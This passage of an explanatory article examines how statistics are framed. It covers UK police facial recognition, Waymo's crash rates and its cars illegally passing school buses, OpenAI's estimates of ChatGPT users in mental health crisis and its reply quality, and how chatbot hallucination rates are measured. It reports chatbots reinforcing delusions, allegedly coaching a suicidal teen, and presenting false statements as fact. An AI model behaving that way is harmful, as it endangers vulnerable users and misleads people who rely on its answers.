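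Essex Police had chosen the test, controlled the vans and could stop using them without anyone's permission, so it had less excuse for the order in which it did things. Big Brother Watch complained that 2.5 million people had already had their faces scanned. A separate test of the same software by the National Physical Laboratory found that it was most likely to match Black men correctly and least likely to match white men correctly, but the difference was not significant.

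### The arguments and the law

Police defend facial recognition mainly by citing arrests. The Met counts more than 2,100 since the start of 2024, about a quarter of them for violence against women and girls, and says that many of these people would otherwise have taken much longer to find. It also reports that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% during the pilot, compared with the same months a year earlier. Without comparing Croydon to a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. According to Big Brother Watch, the Cambridge research in Essex found no noticeable effect on crime.

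Most people seem to support the technology, although the Met overstates the evidence. It says that 85% of Londoners back live facial recognition "to keep them safe", but the BBC reports that survey respondents supported the narrower use of finding serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk. Home Office research found that 64% favored police facial recognition in general and 11% opposed it.

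Big Brother Watch's deeper objection is to scanning millions of people who aren't suspected of anything, which a lower error rate wouldn't resolve. The group and Shaun Thompson challenged the Met in court, but judges ruled in 2026 that the force's policy complies with human rights law, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The commissioner, Mark Rowley, cited 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in the previous year. The Met plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, and the government is increasing the number of camera vans for forces in England and Wales to 50.

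No act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the government's plan, announced on November 4, 2026, to pass one and to create an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police biometrics, welcomed the plan two weeks later but asked who would decide whether each technology works, how national standards would emerge and whether the new body would have enough money.

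For now, police forces publish figures in whatever form they like. *Live facial recognition*, Greater Manchester Police's reply to an information request, states that there is no national false alert rate. It gives the force's own rate to five significant figures, 0.00015588%, although that rate is calculated from one false alert.

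## Waymo's crash reductions and school bus violations

Like British police forces, American driverless car companies largely choose which figures to publish. They must report their crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate unless a company volunteers its mileage. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its mileage, and its figures show far fewer crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance. In the autumn of 2025, however, a Texas school district found on its own cameras that Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, which the crash rates had not shown.

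### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo's safety page covers the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes in those miles with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
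|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 357 |

Readers get both the relative and the absolute reduction, so they can estimate that Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. For the human baseline, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its taxis drive most. The baseline depends heavily on location. For injury crashes, it is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95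 in Phoenix.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human baseline for such crashes to compensate. Without this correction, the baseline would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction to the other two baselines in the table.

Waymo compares crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile, because it records only its own cars' miles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a reporter who divided the national number of crashes by the national mileage would make Waymo look almost twice as bad by comparison.

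Three serious crashes is a small number for calculating a rate. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%. An earlier edition of Waymo's page gave a reduction of 92%, or 35 fewer crashes, which also implies about three serious crashes. The count may still rise, because Waymo needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious and marks the case "unknown" until it gets one.

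### Independent checks and missing figures

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, made its own comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) uses crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

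Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute made its judgment independently but depended on Waymo for the mileage. It couldn't calculate rates for the other driverless companies in the data because none had published their mileage. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the federal data system wasn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

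Some of Waymo's advantage could come from its cars being newer than most people's. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, made with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains little. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But Waymo's reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is as large as its reduction in injury crashes, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

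Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough for a reliable one. If human drivers would average two fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, a company no safer than they are would still have about a 14% chance of having none. The data also exclude freeways and contain almost no driving in snow. The human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison shows that Waymo is safer than ordinary traffic, but not how it compares with a sober, attentive driver.

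Tesla has published its safety figures as miles driven per crash, mainly for driver-assistance software that a person must supervise. These figures measure the software and the person together, so they can't show how the software would perform alone. If people use the software mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, comparing it with all driving will make it look safer than it is. Miles per crash also makes improvements hard to judge. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by half, while going from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by 25%, although both add 250,000 miles.

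### From one video to a recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until students have finished getting on or off. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while students were getting off. A media report of this led NHTSA to open an inquiry on October 17. The opening record, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this incident, but the regulator noted that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week and thought it likely that there had been others.

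The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin Independent School District to check its bus camera footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo. But the cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles between August 19 and November 14, the station reported in *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

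On November 20, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). In one case, a car had passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused.

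By then, Waymo had found a fault and installed a fix. Its account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting behind a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and the company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17.

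The district's letter therefore came too late to prompt this fix, but it probably helped bring about the recall. On November 24, the director of NHTSA's defects office cited the 19 incidents in an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), and asked whether the company planned to file a recall. Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided to file one.

Waymo filed the recall on December 10. It covered the software of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. The filing put the fault and the date of the repair on the public record, so anyone with later footage could check whether the repair had worked.

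### Whether the repair worked

The district's count of violations caught on camera rose to 20 and then, by mid-January, to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Harris (2026) put the count at 25 in an April column.

| Period | New violations on Austin's cameras | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 14, 2025 | 19 | 19 |
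| Mid-November to mid-January | 5 | 24 |
| Mid-January to early April 2026 | 1 | 25 |

The district had told Waymo in November that the fix wasn't working, because five of the first 19 violations came after the company announced it. But all five happened while Waymo was still updating its cars, so they were much weaker evidence of a remaining problem than the violations after November 17. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests. Two or three more violations followed.

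The fix may have removed the fault it targeted but left others. Waymo linked only 12 citations to that fault, fewer than the 19 violations in Austin, so some of those violations probably had different causes. One later violation certainly did. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Austin's count included violations with any cause, so it tested whether children were safe better than a check on the one fault Waymo had repaired.

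On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after November 17, 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential, and opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

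Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but the rate could still have fallen. The fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards could cover most of a year, during which Waymo was driving more miles each week. In Austin, incidents fell from 1.5 a week to one in nearly three months.

But Austin's figures don't explain the regulator's either. Of the district's 25 violations, 19 came before the fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions six more in Atlanta. Even if all six came after the fix, the two districts would have had 19 violations before it and 12 after. NHTSA's list probably includes many incidents that neither district published, and the public can't tell where they happened or how serious they were.

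Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to see and report the violation, and few places can check as thoroughly as Austin.

### Why the crash rate missed the problem

Waymo's crash rate and Austin's count can both be right because they measure different events. A crash rate that covers all driving can hide a dangerous fault in a rare situation. Waymo told NHTSA that the school bus fault had caused no collisions, so it added nothing to the crash rate. Even if a car had seriously injured a child at a bus stop, Waymo's serious crashes would have risen from about three to about four, and the reduction would still have been 93%.

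When CBS News asked about the federal inquiry, Waymo replied that it had a fivefold reduction in injury crashes and 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Those figures are a good reason to choose a Waymo over an ordinary taxi, but a parent can't use them to judge whether the car will stop for a school bus.

The count of violations was also much easier for outsiders to use. The district had the footage, so it didn't need Waymo's data or permission. FOX 7 Austin's *All Austin ISD buses will have stop-arm cameras for 2025-26 school year* reported plans to equip the whole fleet that year, so the district could check every route. Detecting a change in the rate of serious crashes would take many millions of miles of driving, but a single dated video could show that a car was still illegally passing buses after the repair.

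### Whether Waymo does better than humans around buses

In December 2025, Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The public figures aren't enough to confirm this. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations to all drivers since August. Waymo's 19 violations equal less than 0.3% of that total, but Waymo also had a tiny share of Austin's cars.

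Harris instead compared violations per vehicle. Austin had just over 100 Waymos and about one violation for every four of them, compared with one for every 263 ordinary vehicles in the area. Waymo's rate was about 65 times higher. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because a taxi may drive all day while a private car sits parked. It also counts every vehicle in greater Austin, many of which may never pass one of the district's buses. If a Waymo meets ten times as many stopped buses as the average car, the ratio falls from 65 to 6.5.

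Phil Koopman, an engineer who specializes in driverless car safety, roughly estimated that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). His estimate is a reason to ask for better data, but it is too rough to settle the question.

The right denominator is the number of times a driver meets a stopped school bus and could illegally pass it. If Waymo's cars had met 1,500 such buses a week in Austin when they were averaging 1.5 violations a week, they would have illegally passed one in every 1,000. That rate would be five times lower than the human rate if human drivers pass one in 200, but five times higher if they pass one in 5,000.

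In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). That count is needed to compare how often Waymo's vehicles and human drivers pass stopped buses. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often humans do this, but the recall report doesn't give the numbers. The school district could estimate the human rate from its own footage by taking a random sample of bus stops and counting both the drivers who stopped and those who didn't. It would have to leave out anyone stuck behind a stopped car, since they had no chance to pass.

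Human drivers may well do badly at stopping for school buses too. In the January 12 incident, five of them passed the same bus, and the Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop. But investigators examined that stop because a Waymo had passed the bus, so it can't be treated as typical. Education Week (2026) cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year nationwide, but that total doesn't measure how often drivers who meet a stopped school bus pass it illegally.

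### Whether a broken rule needs a baseline

Waymo reasonably warns that counts can mislead, because a company that drives more will have more incidents even while its rate falls. Austin's cameras recorded thousands of violations by human drivers that year, but the 19 by Waymo got national coverage. Waymo's pedestrian injury crashes were 93% below the human baseline, yet someone who saw only the videos could conclude that driverless cars are more dangerous to children than human drivers.

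The law requires every driver to stop for a stopped school bus, and a driver with an excellent record still gets a ticket for failing to. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". He was comparing one person with a fleet of about 100 cars, so some repeat violations were to be expected. But those cars run the same software, so a fault in one is probably in all of them, and one update can reach them all.

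Which argument is stronger depends on how someone wants to use the count of school bus violations. The count was enough to justify demanding a repair, because Waymo could make its cars stop for buses without giving up any of its reduction in crashes. The fault was unacceptable however often human drivers do the same thing, because Waymo could fix it.

If Waymo had taken its cars off the road during school hours, some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass stopped buses and have more crashes that injure people. The district could not know whether children would be safer without the comparison that nobody had published. Koopman suggests more limited precautions, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route the cars away from stopped buses. Waymo could have taken either precaution while it worked on the software.

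## ChatGPT users in mental health crisis as a share and a count

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, show signs of a mental health crisis, but not how often ChatGPT replies badly to them. By contrast, Austin's school district counted how often Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped buses, but nobody published how many stopped buses the cars had met.

Outsiders can't read people's chats, so only OpenAI could make these estimates. It published them on October 27, 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The last column shows each share of users multiplied by 800 million, the number of weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that month.

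| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added. In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

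OpenAI called the conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare". Reporters converted the shares into counts and led with those, as in Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* gave both the shares and the counts, and called the counts "disturbingly large in absolute terms".

### What both forms leave out

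The share shows how common these conversations are among users. The count is more useful for planning, for example if a crisis line wants to know how many people chatbots might refer to it. But the count also grows as ChatGPT gains users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so at the same share, the 1.2 million would have become 1.35 million.

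Both figures cover a single week. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about suicide every week for a year would appear in all 52 weekly counts, so multiplying one week's count by 52 would not give the number of people affected in a year.

Some outlets misstated what the numbers counted. V2 Radio reported that the 1.2 million people had conversations indicating they were planning to take their own lives, but the figure counts people whose conversations showed explicit signs of "potential suicidal planning or intent", which is a weaker claim. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07% figure, which covers only psychosis and mania.

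Neither the share nor the count shows how ChatGPT affected these users. The 1.2 million could include people it persuaded to call a friend, people whose condition it made worse and people it didn't affect.

OpenAI's figures also have no baseline. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's share, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unusually healthy, because the two figures measure different things. The American figure covers anyone in one age group who had serious thoughts of suicide over a year. OpenAI's covers users of all ages around the world, over a week, and includes only those who explicitly told the chatbot. A fairer comparison would ask users and non-users of the same age in the same country the same questions. Even then, a higher rate among users wouldn't prove that ChatGPT had caused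 it, because people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

### How well ChatGPT replied

OpenAI published three other kinds of figures about ChatGPT's replies. It compared the October 3 version of its GPT-5 model with the August version, both in real use and on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic. Clinicians OpenAI had recruited compared the new version's replies with those of an older model, GPT-4o.

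| | Fall in substandard replies in real use | Hard test, August model | Hard test, October model | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The hard-test columns show the share of replies that software graded as meeting OpenAI's standard. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, and that the error rates don't represent normal use.

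Several reporters missed the warning. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported the 91% as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to helplines 9% of the time. But the 9% is a share of replies to deliberately difficult conversations, and a reply could fail for reasons unrelated to helplines. LBC applied the same score to everyone who talks to ChatGPT about suicide and concluded that "tens of thousands" would get an undesirable response. Its calculation was also wrong, since 9% of 1.2 million is 108,000.

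The choice of test cases also favors the new model. If a company picks conversations that its old model handled badly, a new model that fails just as often but in different conversations will score higher than the old one. The jump from 27% to 92% is therefore weak evidence of how much ChatGPT improved overall.

The clinicians saw a smaller improvement than OpenAI's other figures imply. In an earlier post, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. If the October version then cut the remaining poor responses by 65%, the total reduction should be about 74%. The clinicians found a reduction of 39%. They were judging hard cases, which may have improved less than ordinary ones. They also only agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, so the scores depend partly on who is judging.

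Outside evidence supports the claim that newer models are better. In August 2026, the research lab Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users in crisis. Newer models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Newer models almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it, but they would still write fiction about suicide when details suggested the user might be writing about themselves.

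Transluce made many of its invented users difficult on purpose, so its percentages, like ImpactBench's, are better for comparing models than for estimating harm in real use.

### False flags when cases are rare

To estimate the 0.15%, OpenAI had to find rare conversations among those of hundreds of millions of users. If 150 of every 100,000 users are in a suicidal crisis, a detector that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce about 999 false flags for every 150 true ones, so about 87% of its flags would be wrong.

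These error rates are only an illustration. OpenAI did not publish its detector's detection rate or false discovery rate. It explained in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, and it compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

The detector in the illustration would flag 1.15% of users, but OpenAI's published figure is 0.15%. If that figure is simply the share of users OpenAI's detector flagged, the detector's false positive rate can't be much above 0.15%. But even a rate of 0.1% would make about two-thirds of the flags wrong, and the true count would be about 400,000 rather than 1.2 million if the detector missed nobody. If it instead made no false flags but missed half of the real cases, the true count would be 2.4 million. OpenAI did not say whether it had corrected its estimate for such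 errors, but it warned that the estimates could "change materially" as its methods improved.

How much a false flag matters depends on the response to it. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a sensitive detector makes sense. Alerting a parent or sending a conversation to a human reviewer is more intrusive, and reviewers have limited time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to check.

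Because so few users are in crisis, it is also hard to tell whether a new model responds to them better. Suppose OpenAI gives two models to a million users each, and 1,500 people in each group are in crisis. The old model replies badly to 45 of them and the new one to 36. That is a 20% improvement, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of nine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports live comparisons of this kind and notes that their error bars are wide.

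### Deaths, lawsuits and product changes

Much of the pressure on OpenAI came before it published the statistic. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him (Fortune (2025)). In early September, OpenAI said it was starting to send conversations that showed acute distress to a more careful model (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)), and it introduced parental controls the same month. The attorneys general of California and Delaware warned the company about its safety (WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*), and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into several chatbot makers. The improved model was already in use when OpenAI published its figures, so the public reaction to them can't have caused any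 of these changes. More likely, the lawsuit and the inquiries encouraged OpenAI to publish.

An earlier episode shows that individual cases could influence OpenAI more than a study did. According to a New York Times investigation, reproduced in part by MIT Media Lab, a study by OpenAI and MIT researchers had troubling findings about heavy users. Safety researchers at OpenAI suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea lapsed. The company returned to it months later, after reports that some users had been severely affected.

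More lawsuits followed the disclosure. Seven more parties sued OpenAI in November 2025, according to PolitiFact. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding better safeguards, citing suicides and other harms linked to chatbots (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. By December 2026, there were also 33 coordinated lawsuits in California, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

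These cases probably stem much more from individual deaths than from the 0.15% figure. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state could use the statistic to argue that OpenAI knew how many vulnerable people used its product, but it would still need evidence of what ChatGPT told them. In a wrongful death case, the evidence has to concern one person. In the Raine case, OpenAI argues that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and a percentage of all users can't establish whether those risk factors explain his death.

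The statistic has been more useful to people arguing that the problem is large. For example, a brief by researchers at Stanford SPIRALS cites the figure of more than a million users.

The measurements also led OpenAI to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. Two weeks later, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on both. OpenAI released it anyway and promised to investigate.

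Platformer had hoped that OpenAI would publish updated figures within six months or a year. In a February 2026 update, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact and described new ways of simulating long conversations, but gave no new estimate of how many users were in crisis.

### The count that California will require

From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators of companion chatbots to report a different number, which is how many times they referred users to a crisis service. They must report it each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and describe how they respond to suicidal users. The office will post data from the reports online, and people injured by a violation can sue (California Legislature's *Bill Text*). The bill became law on October 13, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, according to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion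 Chatbots 2025)*.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the law defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and includes several exemptions. This definition could cover ChatGPT, although a California Legislature analysis contrasted general-purpose chatbots with products marketed as companions.

A referral count is a poor measure of safety, since a chatbot that missed every crisis would have a count of zero. The count could rise because the chatbot gained users, because more of its users were in crisis, because it got better at recognizing them, or because it began showing a helpline number to people who didn't need it.

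A referral to a crisis line does not show that the person got help. ChatGPT suggested the US crisis line, 988, to Sophie Rottenberg, who later died by suicide. It is unclear whether she contacted it, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her mother believes the chatbot kept Sophie from confiding in other people.

A July 2025 draft of the bill would also have made companies report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user or the chatbot raised them, and undergo regular third-party audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. By September, the reporting duty covered only the referral count and the companies' protocols. Operators must still measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but the Daily Journal notes that the law doesn't say which methods are suitable. With the frequency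 figure, the public could have compared the number of referrals with the number of conversations that seemed to call for one.

### The missing failure rate

The most useful missing figure is the share of real conversations with explicit suicidal signs in which ChatGPT gave a harmful or inadequate reply. OpenAI must have estimated something close to this to calculate that substandard replies fell by 65%, but it published only the relative reduction. If each of the 1.2 million users had one such conversation a week, a fall from 10% to 3.5% would leave 42,000 bad replies a week, while a fall from 1% to 0.35% would leave 4,200.

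The rate would need to separate kinds of failure. OpenAI counts any reply that does "not fully comply" with its standard, which could include a reply that omits a helpline and one that encourages someone to die. Regulators would have good reason to treat encouragement to die as an emergency even if it were extremely rare. Clinicians outside the company could check the rate by reading a random sample of conversations with the users' identities removed. The sample would need to include some conversations that the detector had not flagged.

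Parents need a similar figure for the alerts that ChatGPT sends them about possible self-harm. Unless they know how often the system fails to send an alert, they can't tell whether the absence of one is reassuring. Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology, lists this failure rate among the things the public doesn't know. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the alerts had failed.

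## Chatbot hallucination rates and single false answers

OpenAI hasn't published how often ChatGPT replies badly to people in crisis, but error rates for ordinary factual questions are easy to find. A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact, and testers use "hallucination rate" for several different measurements. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.8% of replies from GPT-5's reasoning version contained at least one major false claim. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5 a hallucination rate of 81%.

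Both figures can be right because the tests differed. OpenAI used everyday ChatGPT traffic, let the model search the web and calculated its rate as a share of replies. Artificial Analysis asked hard questions, didn't allow searching and calculated its rate only from the questions that the model didn't answer correctly.

OpenAI also counted individual claims and found that 4.5% were wrong. The choice between counting claims and counting replies mattered more for an older model, o3, which had errors in 12.7% of its claims and major errors in 22.0% of its replies. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines hallucination differently, as answering when the model should have declined. In one of its tests, 100 questions came without supporting evidence, so even a true answer counted as a hallucination.

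### How declining to answer lowers the rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes Artificial Analysis's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, filtered so that only an expert would know the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A second model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

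The firm calculates its hallucination rate by dividing the number of incorrect answers by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or refused to answer. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one. Two hypothetical models show how far this rate can differ from other ways of counting the same errors.

| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
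|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong | 24 | 21 |
| Declined | 16 | 49 |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly (the firm's measure) | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong, out of answers given | 29% | 41% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 24% | 21% |

A hallucinates twice as much as B by the firm's measure, but a reader has more reason to doubt an answer from B than one from A. The reader needs to know what share of the answers a chatbot gives are wrong, just as the clerk at the bank needed the false discovery rate.

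The firm's measure suits a company that passes declined questions to its staff, because it shows what share of the questions that staff should have handled got a false answer instead. A manager budgeting for complaints needs the share of all questions that got a false answer. That share is almost the same for both models, although B also leaves staff with 49 questions to answer.

Real models can switch places in the same way. When the test launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 64% for Grok 4. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Grok 4 got 39% right and about 39% wrong. So when Haiku gave an answer, it was wrong more often than right, while Grok 4 was wrong about half the time.

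A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but be useless. For its main ranking, the firm therefore subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which gives A a score of 36 and B a score of 9. Jackson and colleagues point out that even under this scoring, a model that never answered would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

The penalty for wrong answers is meant to discourage guessing. OpenAI researchers argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers end up training models to guess.

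### The latest rates and how people reported them

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The firm put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% in late October and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November.

The most accurate model on the list was Claude Fable 5.1, which got 68% of the questions right. Its overall score of 46 means it got about 22% wrong, so its hallucination rate was about 69%. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Someone who switched from Carbon to Fable would get nine more right answers per 100 questions and 17 more wrong ones. That could suit a researcher who checks every answer but not a pharmacist with no time to check.

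Few readers could tell from the coverage what the hallucination rate measures. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time". The firm's figure for Carbon is 11%, and 4.2% is close to its figure for Argon, so the article may have confused the two models. It also left out the denominator. Neither percentage is a share of the time or of all answers. The article then compared the figure with error rates for summarizing documents, as if the two kinds of test differed only in difficulty.

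Voronoi, a data graphics site, presented an earlier set of the firm's rates as what users encounter in the real world. But most users don't ask questions chosen to defeat leading models, and many let the chatbot search the web. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 blog post on arrowtsx.dev, explained the measure correctly, but its summary line was that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2, a free Chinese model. Their rates were 86% and 28%. GPT-5.5 would have given three times as many false answers only if both models had got about the same number of questions right.

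The firm's own headlines also leave out context. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as its predecessor, because its rate had fallen from 92% to 51%. That is a fair description of the test results. Astra also got 4 percentage points more of the questions right, so it wasn't simply declining to answer more often. The firm noted that some other models had lowered their rates while becoming less accurate, which a buyer who looked only at the hallucination rate would miss.

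Between September and November, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise from Astra's 51% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

### The broadcasters' test

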